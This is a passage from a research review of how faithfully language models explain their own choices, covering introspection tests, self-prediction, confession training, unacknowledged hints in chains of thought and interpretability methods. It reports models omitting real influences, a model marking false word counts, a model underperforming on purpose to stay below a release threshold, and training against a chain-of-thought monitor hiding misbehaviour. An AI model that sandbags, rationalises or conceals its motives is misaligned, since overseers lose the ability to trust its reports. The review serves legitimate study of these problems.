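These correlations don't show how a model arrives at its report. It might have access to the process behind its choices. As it reads the two listings, the network computes how much each attribute counts, and the report could draw on those activations. Or the model might silently simulate the choice and describe the result, just as a person can tell you whether she would laugh at a joke by imagining hearing it, without knowing what makes it funny. Or it might have a learned self-description. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices could also make a model more likely to write that Macbeth likes quiet, much as it would write that Paris is in France, without drawing on the process that makes the choices.

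Plunkett and colleagues say that they did not test whether their models introspect, and that a learned self-description could explain the results. Using characters makes that explanation more likely, because a careful reader of Macbeth's 50 choices could describe his taste without being Macbeth. Simulation is a poorer explanation, because simulating the choice in the worked example yields only "B", which is far too little information to recover five weights. The model would have to simulate many choices silently before writing its first number.

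Further tests on the same models could separate the explanations:

| Test | If the model has access | If it simulates its answer | If it learned a self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for all five weights at once | Accurate | Poor | Accurate |
| Alter activations so that quiet counts for more in choices | Reported weight on quiet rises | Predicted choices shift | Report stays the same |
| Train a second model on the same examples and look at where the two choose differently | Each reports its own weights | Each predicts its own choices | Both reports follow the shared examples |

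*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes an experiment in which Wang and colleagues made a model risk-seeking by training only a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's activations. The model could still report that it was risk-seeking. Lindsey takes this as a sign that such self-knowledge is partly introspective. The result makes it unlikely that training created two separate habits, one of choosing and one of describing. But a vector that represents something like "risk" could push the model's choices and self-descriptions in the same direction without either depending on the other.

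### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, had earlier asked models to predict their own behaviour. In a typical question, they gave a model the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" and asked what the second character of its completion would be. A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". The models had to answer without a chain of thought. They were bad at this until the researchers fine-tuned them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompt from 33 to 49 per cent.

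The researchers also trained each model to predict another one. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. With more examples of Llama's behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35 per cent, still well below Llama's accuracy on itself. The models' advantage in predicting themselves therefore can't come entirely from a description that any model could learn from the examples.

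Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about GPT-4o itself in the training. On prompts where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its predictions of its own answers matched the new ones 35.4 per cent of the time and the old ones 21.7 per cent. If the predictions had come from a fixed description of itself, they should have kept matching the old answers.

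Simulation explains these results well, and Binder and colleagues think it is the likely mechanism. It would also explain where the models failed. They couldn't predict the tone of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character, which are hard to work out without writing the text. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 per cent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 per cent.

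Simulation tells a model little about its motives. A model that simulates the condo choice can foresee that it will pick B without learning anything about the role of floor area. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) adds that a model may predict itself better than another model does simply because the two differ in their training data or in how they learn. Testing in both directions, as Binder and colleagues did, shows that neither model is just the better predictor, but it doesn't remove this problem, because every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other.

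*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It uses tests designed to separate self-knowledge from outside inference, and finds that leading models have privileged access to how they would respond, even though nobody trained them for this. Their performance did not carry over easily from one task to another.

### Reports of altered activations

The architecture allows a model access to its own processing, though some sceptics doubt this because a model can write convincing explanations just by imitating human ones. When a model writes a new token, it draws on activations that it computed for earlier tokens, as well as on the words themselves. Some trace of how it arrived at B may therefore be available when a buyer asks why, but experiments have to establish whether the model uses it.

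Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested whether a model can notice changes to its own activations. He recorded the model's activations for a prompt such as "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average for prompts about other words, and used the difference as a vector for the concept. He then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its mind, added the vector while it answered, and asked whether it noticed anything. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

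Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported a thought before naming it, so the model could not have inferred the injection from its own writing. A self-description learned in training can't explain the successes either, because Lindsey injected the "thought" during the test. The models also added details that Lindsey suspects are made up, such as Opus 4.1's claim that one injected concept stood out "unnaturally".

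Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to stated motives. He asked a model for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If he had added the vector for "bread" to its activations while it read the sentence, it more often accepted the word as its own. Adding the vector after the word had no such effect. The model evidently checked the word against something it had computed earlier, which is a real but narrow form of access to its own computation.

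When the model accepted the word, though, it also invented a reason why bread had come to mind. It then described that reason as odd and backed away from it, but in the other example Lindsey gives, it stood by its invented reason. These reasons resemble P.S.'s explanation that he had stood up to stretch, except that the model's replies also contained some information about what it had intended. The two experiments also worked best at different layers of the network, so the models probably have several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability to look inward.

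Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass the injection test by noticing only that something is odd. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but left its activations alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported injected thoughts in these trials too. The models still couldn't tell the two kinds of interference apart when the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a possible answer. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Claude because its internals are not public. They conclude that the evidence is insufficient, not that models can't introspect.

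They also argue that an accurate report with the right cause is not enough for introspection. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers grew too large would be accurate, but in their view it would not represent the model's state as a state. Lindsey sets a similar condition and agrees that he has not shown directly that models meet it. This condition matters for whether a model is aware of itself in any interesting sense. A condo buyer would not need it, because a simple mechanism that reliably reported which attributes counted would give her all the information she wanted.

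The harder problem for her is whether success on these tasks extends to reporting reasons. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations during one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. OLMo 3 32B, a model whose stages of training are all public, answered correctly 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 37.7 per cent when the researchers made the change at a later layer. But a simple classifier trained on the activations got 99.1 per cent, and such a classifier got 37 per cent even on an untrained network with random weights. The alteration is very easy to detect, so reporting it is weak evidence that a model could report how it weighed quiet against floor area.

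### Confessing an act without its motive

Developers can also train models to report on themselves. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that can write a confession after its answer, listing the instructions it should have followed and whether it did. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing the model admits lowers the reward for its answer. In one example, the model had to alternate sentences of 12 and 18 words. It wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to suggest that the counts were right, then confessed that they weren't. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4 per cent of cases on average.

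A model can make this kind of confession by rereading its answer and counting the words, as anybody else could. It reports what it did but not why. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that shows the difference. The test gives a model a reason to do badly on purpose, because a score above 50 per cent would stop its developers from releasing it. After training, the model seemed to confess less well on this test than before. In most of the failed confessions, it admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it had done so to stay under the threshold. Barak and colleagues call these borderline cases, which is fair if the aim is to catch misconduct, but the confessions still leave out the motive.

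They suggest that a confessing model may have an advantage over an outside monitor, because it can draw on the activations from its original answer. They had not yet tested this by comparing a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's. If both kinds of confession were equally accurate, rereading the answer would be enough to explain that accuracy.

### Reported motivation and behaviour

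Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, studied preferences nobody had deliberately installed. They asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks, such as explaining a piece of code or counting to a billion. The ratings were consistent. A model's first and second answers correlated at 0.88 on average. In separate conversations, the models chose between pairs of tasks, twice for each pair. When a model picked the same task both times, it had rated that task an average of 12 points higher than the other. Ratings also correlated at 0.33 with the quality of the work and at 0.31 with apparent effort, both as judged by a language model.

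Reported motivation modestly tracks behaviour, but this need not involve self-knowledge. Anyone can guess that counting to a billion is unattractive, and no model will do it well. To show that they contain private information, a model's ratings would have to predict its choices better than another model's ratings of the same tasks do. Some of the reports seem to imitate human ones. The models claimed to be highly motivated to volunteer at an animal shelter, as one group of human participants expected a person to be, while a separate group expected an AI system to be unmotivated.

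Nahum and colleagues also added a sentence before some tasks. Promising the model $1,000 raised its reported motivation and made it more likely to choose the task. Telling it that its effort would make no difference lowered its reported motivation, made it avoid the task and led to worse work. The encouraging sentences reliably raised reported motivation, but they improved effort and quality only for some models.

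Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, found that wording could change models' reports while their situation stayed the same. He gave four leading models of late 2025 an impossible task in which a system rejected all the data they submitted, each time for a new reason. With every action, the models had to rate their strain from 1 to 7. They could also use a tool described as clearing their "accumulated state" and returning them to a neutral baseline, but it only sent back a message. After using it, they rated their strain 1.17 points lower on average. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5's reports went from "frustrated" to "cautiously optimistic", although it was no closer to succeeding.

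A tool that only checked the system's status had much less effect. Most of the drop came from how Szeider had described the resetting tool, since the description still produced the drop when the tool returned a plainer message. He then told the models to treat such language as cosmetic and to rate only their progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still reported relief, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool.

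These reports are clearly useless as a measure of progress on the task, but it is less clear whether they were false. Szeider compares the tool to a sugar pill, which can make a patient feel less pain and so report relief accurately. The description might likewise have changed the models' activations, and the models might then have reported that change. The experiment didn't measure strain independently of the ratings, so it can't show whether the reports were accurate.

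Preferences are easier to check, because they show up in choices. A researcher could tell one of Plunkett and colleagues' models that a "recalibration" has made Macbeth care more about natural light, ask the model to report his weights again, and then have it choose between new pairs of condos. If its choices shifted towards brighter condos as much as the reported weight did, the report would still be accurate. If only the report shifted, the model would be basing it on the wording of the prompt.

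## Ways a stated motive can fail to be the cause

The condo model's explanation, "I chose A for the natural light", has two faults. It cites the light, which didn't affect the choice, and omits the price, which did. Either fault can occur without the other. A model that gave both the light and the price as its reasons would be wrong only about the light. A model that chose A for its price and size but mentioned only the size would be giving a true but incomplete explanation.

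Most experiments look for missing causes, because researchers can produce them on demand by planting hints in questions.

### Hints that models follow without mentioning

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), they arranged the answers to example questions in a positional pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. The models changed their answers to follow these cues but did not mention the cues in their chains of thought.

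Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a larger test in 2025 on two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, with each hint pointing to a particular option. Whenever a model switched to that option, they checked whether it acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates only modestly before the gains levelled off.

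Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, most of them from late 2025 and early 2026. Out of 10,276 answers that switched to the hinted option, 69.7 per cent came with an acknowledgement. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with a model's size. The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

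| What the hint told the model | Switched answers that acknowledged it (%) |
|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 |
| A data label gives this as the answer | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the key | 79.4 |

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. For the professor hint, counting any phrase like "the professor believes" gave a rate of 97.3 per cent. The 53.9 per cent in the table comes from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Many chains of thought evidently mentioned the professor without giving the professor's opinion as a reason. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8 per cent here, almost twice its rate in Chen and colleagues' test. Young attributes the difference to more explicit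 hints, a looser standard and possible updates to the model.

A user who reads only the final answer is much less likely to see the hint mentioned. In a rough count of keywords, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought referred to the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. But the prompt asked them to select exactly one answer, so the final text may have been too short to discuss the hint.

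Hints also go unmentioned in newer commercial models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each model they picked 60 science questions that it could usually answer correctly, and put a wrong answer in a data tag beside each question. Like Eftekharizadeh, they subtracted the rate without the hint:

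P(tagged answer, tag not acknowledged | tag) − P(tagged answer | no tag)

The result was 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron 3, and 38 points for GPT-5.5. All eleven models chose the wrong answer more often with the tag than without it.

When the tag contained a calculation instead of the answer, most models stopped following it. Claude Opus 4.8 still often followed it, and almost always said so. The likely reason is that a model that can't do a calculation in a single forward pass has to write out the steps, where readers can see the hint's influence. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that some of the models may only have been unable or unwilling to solve the calculation. If the explanation is right, a chain of thought is most likely to omit simple influences, such as an expert's opinion or an item's place in a list, because they can affect the answer without any written reasoning.

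Emails, files and web pages also influence models that work as agents. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's views. In one case, the user asked about a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the evidence indicated whether the user was liberal or conservative. The researchers checked whether the model's chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer to those views. Every model stated such a decision less often when the evidence came from a tool than when the same words were in the user's message. The gap was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. All 15 models also stated it less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material, such as an email chain, than when they read a summary.

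### Omissions in ordinary decisions

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for unstated causes without planting an answer. They asked seven models to decide whether to interview job candidates, approve loans or admit students. Another language model read a few applications and proposed attributes that might affect the decisions, such as religion or fluency in Spanish. The researchers then wrote two versions of each application, meant to differ only in that attribute, and compared the decisions. They reported an attribute if it shifted the decisions significantly and the model cited it in at most 30 per cent of its responses where the two decisions differed.

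Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the applicant's debts an insurmountable concern in one version and said good credit outweighed them in the other. Debt matters in lending and may well have influenced both decisions, but the explanations left out why it counted for more in one.

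Most effects in this study were a few percentage points, and the models often cited the attributes. Of the model-attribute combinations that didn't qualify as hidden influences, 83 per cent failed because the model had cited the attribute. The researchers use "bias" to mean any systematic shift, fair or unfair.

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) found a larger effect in four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, making choices such as whether to halt a deployment. Changing a report's framing reversed between half and four-fifths of the decisions selected for this test. In their rationales, the models acknowledged the framing only 20 to 68 per cent of the time. They mentioned changed numbers far more often, perhaps because a number is easier to name than a framing.

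### Arguments for whichever answer comes out

A model may also give a reason that played no part in its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for this by asking 15 models pairs of questions where exactly one answer is yes, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X.

Researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that places on different continents aren't south of each other in any meaningful sense, and answered no again. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 99 per cent of the time to the first and 63 per cent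 of the time to the second. If its argument about hemispheres had determined the first answer, the same argument should have led it to answer yes to the second. In other pairs of questions, models kept the same argument but changed the facts, such as by giving one film two different release dates.

The researchers counted a pair only if a model's accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions and its errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on questions of that type. In the river example, the accuracies were 99 and 37 per cent. By this standard, GPT-4o-mini argued for contradictory answers in 13.49 per cent of 4,834 pairs, DeepSeek R1 in 0.37 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it could reason at length first, in 0.04 per cent, or two pairs. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025.

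Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the models lean towards an answer first and then argue for it. They found signs of this in the models' activations before the reasoning began, but they say they haven't established that explanation. The wording of a question may instead affect which facts a model recalls, and those facts may determine its answer. In that case, the stated argument would be a real cause of the answer, and the fault would lie in the model's recall.

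Dhoot and colleagues saw such arguments appear when they tested OLMo 3 at successive stages of its training. After it had learned to imitate examples, the model often derived the right answer, noticed that the planted one was different, and wrote that it was deferring to the planted one. After the next stage, which trained it to prefer some responses over others, it followed hints less often. But when it did follow one, it tended to rework its argument until it reached the planted answer, then present that answer as its own insight. The evidence comes from one family of models, but it suggests that ordinary training can turn a candid account of following a hint into a rationalisation.

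Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a well-known example of a model's explanation not matching its computation. It describes two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path estimates the sum, the other works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

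Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to work out for itself how to do them. Carrying the 1 is a method rather than a motive, but a stated motive could differ from the cause of a choice in the same way. A model might learn how to weigh condos from one part of its training and how to talk about choosing a home from another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the full account of the research, covers several other cases. In one, the model claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no trace of a calculation. Their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, so finding no trace is weaker evidence than finding the two paths for addition.

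Models can also be wrong about what would have changed their answers. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, asked models with 1 to 70 billion weights to classify texts and then rewrite them so that the classification would change. The models gave some of the rewritten texts the same classification as before. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at this task. It also found that guiding the models with rationales made their explanations more plausible but less faithful. The edits were smaller and closer to those a person would make, but they changed the models' decisions less often.

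### Asking for reasons first can change the choice

If a model gives its reasons before it chooses, it can't be making them up to fit a choice it has already written. But asking for reasons may change the choice. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, asked models to answer a survey as particular residents, such as a Republican who rents. The survey asked whether they would support affordable housing 2 miles or an eighth of a mile from home. Three models answered the same prompts with no explanation, with an explanation after the choice, and with an explanation before it. The table gives the share of 360 answers that differed from the model's answer with no explanation.

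| Model | Explanation after the choice (%) | Explanation before the choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6 | 20.6 |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6 | 29.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4 | 35.3 |

The middle column roughly shows how much the answers vary anyway, since an explanation can't affect a choice that comes before it, although the request for one could have. Against that baseline, explaining first changed about 34 per cent of Gemma's answers, 17 per cent of Qwen's and perhaps 9 per cent of Phi-4's. Gemma and Qwen became less supportive of the housing on average, while Phi-4's changes largely cancelled out. All three models referred to distance more often when they explained first, by 14 to 34 percentage points. Writing about distance may have made it count for more, though Cai and colleagues didn't test this.

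Reasons a model gives before choosing may accurately explain that choice, but they don't explain the choice it would have made if nobody had asked for reasons. If a condo buyer who normally gets recommendations without explanations asks for reasons first to check the model, the request could change the recommendation. The three models are small and were role-playing survey respondents, so the rates for leading models giving advice could be very different.

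### Fluent self-criticism

When a model admits a bias, its explanation may sound especially trustworthy. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested six models in July 2026 on three handwritten exam answers about happiness by people aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal, and the 45-year-old's was about season tickets for ice hockey. The models matched the answers to the ages and stated their confidence. Random guessing would have got a third of the matches right. In most sessions, Lee then revealed the true ages and asked the models what had led to their guesses.

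| Model | Correct matches (%) | Average confidence (%) | Explanations containing "stereotyp-" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94 | 67 | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76 | 87 | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63 | 64 | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35 | 73 | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 86 | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23 | 88 | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 wrote about stereotyping far more often than any other model, and was the least accurate and most confident. The accuracy and confidence figures are for the plainest version of the task, while the explanations come from three versions. Having more mistakes to explain can't be the whole reason DeepSeek V4 wrote about stereotyping so often, because GPT-4o did almost as badly and hardly ever used the word.

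DeepSeek's diagnosis may have been correct, since it probably did take formal writing as a sign of age. But it wrote the diagnosis after reading the right answers, from which anyone could work out what had gone wrong. In a separate version of the task, Lee gave the models a hint about how to avoid the mistake by telling them beforehand that writers may adapt their style to their readers. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63 to 84 per cent, while DeepSeek's showed no detectable change.

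The study used only three texts, chosen because they go against stereotypes, and it counted a word stem without checking that the models always applied it to themselves. It is good evidence that self-criticism and good judgement do not always occur together, but not of how often one occurs without the other.

### Which motives models tend to name

Explanations also depend on which motives a model readily puts into words. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, studied the motives that models ascribe to people in stories, not those they give for their own behaviour. In one story, Stephan learns that his colleagues at an insurance company have given customers misleading advice. Depending on the version, he keeps quiet or reports it to his company, the regulator or a newspaper.

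In an earlier study, 201 people wrote why they thought Stephan acted as he did. Between 8.5 and 16.3 per cent of their answers, depending on the version of the story, said that he wanted to harm, embarrass or get back at his colleagues. Gemma 4 12B completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version, and named such a motive in at most 1 per cent of completions. When the researchers added a sentence giving Stephan a grudge, the share rose to between 55 and 93 per cent. The model can evidently write about malice but seldom does unless the story includes a reason for it.

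Gemma and four Claude models also rated the motives of a doctor who reports a colleague's fraud. They rated the doctor as less self-interested, less hostile and more concerned for others than people did. Wu and Shi compared Gemma's ratings with readings of its activations, and the comparison suggested that Gemma overstated the good motives but didn't hide the bad ones. Since the characters are fictional, nobody can say whose ratings were right, and people may be too ready to suspect a whistleblower.

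If models draw on the same vocabulary to explain themselves, they may also describe their own choices too kindly. A model might write that it wanted to give the buyer the best advice when it was telling her what she seemed to want to hear. Some evidence counts against a general bias of this kind. In Young's experiment, models acknowledged the stolen answer key more often than any other hint. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. But acknowledging a stolen key in a chain of thought is different from telling a customer about a selfish motive.

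Researchers could test whether models are biased towards stating respectable motives by fine-tuning one model to favour condos that pay the agent a higher commission and another to favour condos near good schools, with equal weights on the two attributes. If the first model mentioned commission much less often than the second mentioned schools, that would be evidence of the bias.

### How much the hint experiments prove

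Critics of the hint experiments point out that ordinary questions don't come with a hint at the answer. Karvonen and colleagues call such tests narrow because they involve one known influence and one expected change. They cite work by Hase and Potts in which a method for training models to explain themselves gained 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 on ordinary test questions. Some of the influences Karvonen and colleagues found in real conversations were much stranger than hints. One model turned a lighthearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the request contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

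The objection is a good reason not to treat 25 or 39 per cent as the rate at which models acknowledge causes in general. But models also omitted causes in the loan decisions and the questions about rivers and films, which involved no planted answers, so omission isn't an artefact of hints.

Another reply is that newer models follow hints less often, which was one of Mayne and colleagues' reasons for designing a different test. How often a hint misleads the reader depends on two rates:

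P(follows the hint without acknowledging it) = P(follows it) × (1 − P(acknowledges it | follows it))

A model that follows 40 per cent of hints and acknowledges three-quarters of those gives an unacknowledged hinted answer 10 per cent of the time, the same as a model that follows 10 per cent of hints and acknowledges none. The second model is harder to manipulate, but when someone does manipulate it, you can't tell from its explanation. Dhoot and colleagues found no significant correlation between how often models follow hints and how often they acknowledge them. GPT-5.5 followed hints only moderately often but left them out of its explanations more than any other model they tested. The hint studies used different hints, questions and standards of acknowledgement, so comparing their results can't show whether models are improving.

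*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) makes the most important objection, that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a short text can't mention everything that affected a computation. Three small models omitted the hint in at least 80 per cent of the cases where it changed their answer, much as in earlier studies. But when the researchers replaced these chains of thought with three dots, the answer changed again in more than 20 per cent of cases in many of the settings, so the chains of thought had contributed to some of the answers. For example, a professor's opinion might prompt a model to think of arguments for option B, which then lead it to choose B. Both the opinion and the arguments would be causes of the answer, and an explanation that gave only the arguments would be partly faithful.

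The researchers also let the models try again. With 16 attempts at each question, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once in almost 90 per cent of cases. They take this as a sign that the omissions were often a matter of selection. However, if the chance were the same for every question, a model that mentioned the professor in only 13 per cent of its attempts would get the same result:

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

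A user normally reads one explanation, not sixteen. When the hint was a data label or a mark beside the answer, further attempts hardly helped.

### Error, omission and deception

Most of these experiments can't establish that a model lied, though a listener who learns that a stated motive was wrong may feel lied to. An error is a false claim about what caused the answer, such as the claim that natural light determined the choice of condo. An omission leaves out something that affected the answer. Every explanation omits something, so an omission matters only if the listener needed to know what was left out, as the buyer needed to know about the price.

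A misleading explanation is deceptive only if the model had information about the real cause that it could have used, and the prospect of misleading the listener steered what it wrote. The split-brain patient P.S. was wrong when he said he had stood up to stretch, but he wasn't deceiving anyone, because the half of his brain that spoke had no information about the instruction. GPT-OSS-120B did have the information when it left the hint out of its final answers, since it had usually just written about the hint in its chain of thought. That meets the first condition but doesn't show that the second is met, because a habit of giving brief answers would produce the same text.

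Researchers can test the second condition by changing what the listener will be able to find out. Suppose they tell the condo model, in half of the conversations, that the buyer will later receive an accurate record of what influenced the choice. Deception would predict that

P(mentions price | do(buyer will get the record)) > P(mentions price | do(buyer won't get it))

The sentence about the record might only remind the model to discuss influences on the choice, so a control group would need a sentence that mentions those influences but gives the buyer no way to check them.

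Gema and colleagues did something similar when they told their models that someone would monitor their reasoning. The effect varied by model, but the gap between views from the user's message and views from a tool never changed by more than 7 percentage points. This is some evidence that fear of detection doesn't explain the gap, though only for open-weight models and one kind of influence.

The buyer may lose the same amount of money whether the model made an error, left something out or deceived her. The difference matters more to a developer. Training on accurate explanations might correct a model that explains its choices badly, as it did for Plunkett and colleagues' models. The same training could teach a deceptive model to write explanations that pass the developer's checks. Bowen Baker and colleagues warned of a similar risk in 2025, when they found that training a model against a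 monitor of its chain of thought can hide the signs of misbehaviour without stopping it.

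## Checking stated motives against a model's internal activity

The condo model's explanation about natural light was either an error or a deception, depending partly on whether the model drew on the price when writing it. Researchers have to examine the model's activations to find out whether it did, because the buyer would read the same words either way.

### What would count as evidence

Eftekharizadeh set out a standard for such evidence in September 2026. The prices are in the conversation, so the network will almost certainly represent them somewhere while it explains its choice, but they may have no effect on the explanation. Altering the activations may change the explanation, but almost any disturbance could do that. His standard therefore requires researchers to compare each edit with a control edit that resembles it as closely as possible but carries no information about the factor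 in question:

specificity = effect of the real edit − effect of the control edit

For the condo model, the test would run as follows:

1. Take many pairs of listings and make a second version of each with the two prices swapped.
2. Fix the answer as A in both versions, so that only the explanation can change, and ask the model why.
3. Find the pattern in the activations that best distinguishes the two versions.
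4. In new conversations, replace that pattern with its counterpart from the swapped version. Measure how far the probabilities for the next word of the explanation move towards those that a real price swap would produce.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 after randomly shuffling the labels that record which condo was cheaper, and subtract the result.
6. Check that the real and control edits changed the activations by similar amounts.

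In Eftekharizadeh's own experiments, the factor was an expert's opinion favouring a wrong option. He found a pattern in Llama-3.2-3B's internal activity that identified almost perfectly which option the expert had named. Erasing it moved the probabilities by only 0.28 per cent as much as changing the expert's opinion did. This effect was larger than that of a random edit, but a pattern fitted to shuffled labels produced 61 to 76 per cent of it. Two other models showed either no clear effect or a negligible one. A fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, met the standard on one measure, but the real edits were roughly three to twelve times as large as the control edits, which could explain the result.

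Eftekharizadeh concludes only that his tests did not establish that the explanations used the expert's opinion. The explanations might have used it by a route he didn't test. Likewise, if the condo model failed the test, the buyer couldn't conclude that its explanation had ignored the price. A pass would also be ambiguous, because swapping the prices while holding the answer at A changes both which condo is cheaper and whether the price supports the answer. His experiments have the same limitation.

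### Turning activations into text

A test like this requires a researcher who already suspects the price. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for cases where researchers don't know what to look for. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the compressed form is a passage of English.

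An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from copies of the model under study. Training repeats four steps:

1. The original model reads some text, and the researchers record its activations at one layer for one token. Call this list of numbers h.
2. The first copy, the activation verbaliser (AV), receives h in the place where a word would normally go and writes a description, z.
3. The second copy, the activation reconstructor (AR), reads only z and produces a new list of numbers, AR(z).
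4. The training procedure rewards the verbaliser when AR(z) is close to h, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

The two copies together minimise

L = E_h E_z [ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

where E_h is an average over recorded activations, E_z is an average over the descriptions that the verbaliser might write of each one, and the double bars measure distance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect and 0 if it is no better than always guessing the average activation. Their NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

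The formula doesn't require z to be true, or even readable. Untrained copies wrote nonsense when they received an activation. So before the main training, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, then trained both copies on these descriptions. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser from drifting too far from the style it learned from them.

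Decoding a model's internal activity into text can help researchers find problems in its training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The decoded text mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the user's message mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

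### Finding a hidden motive

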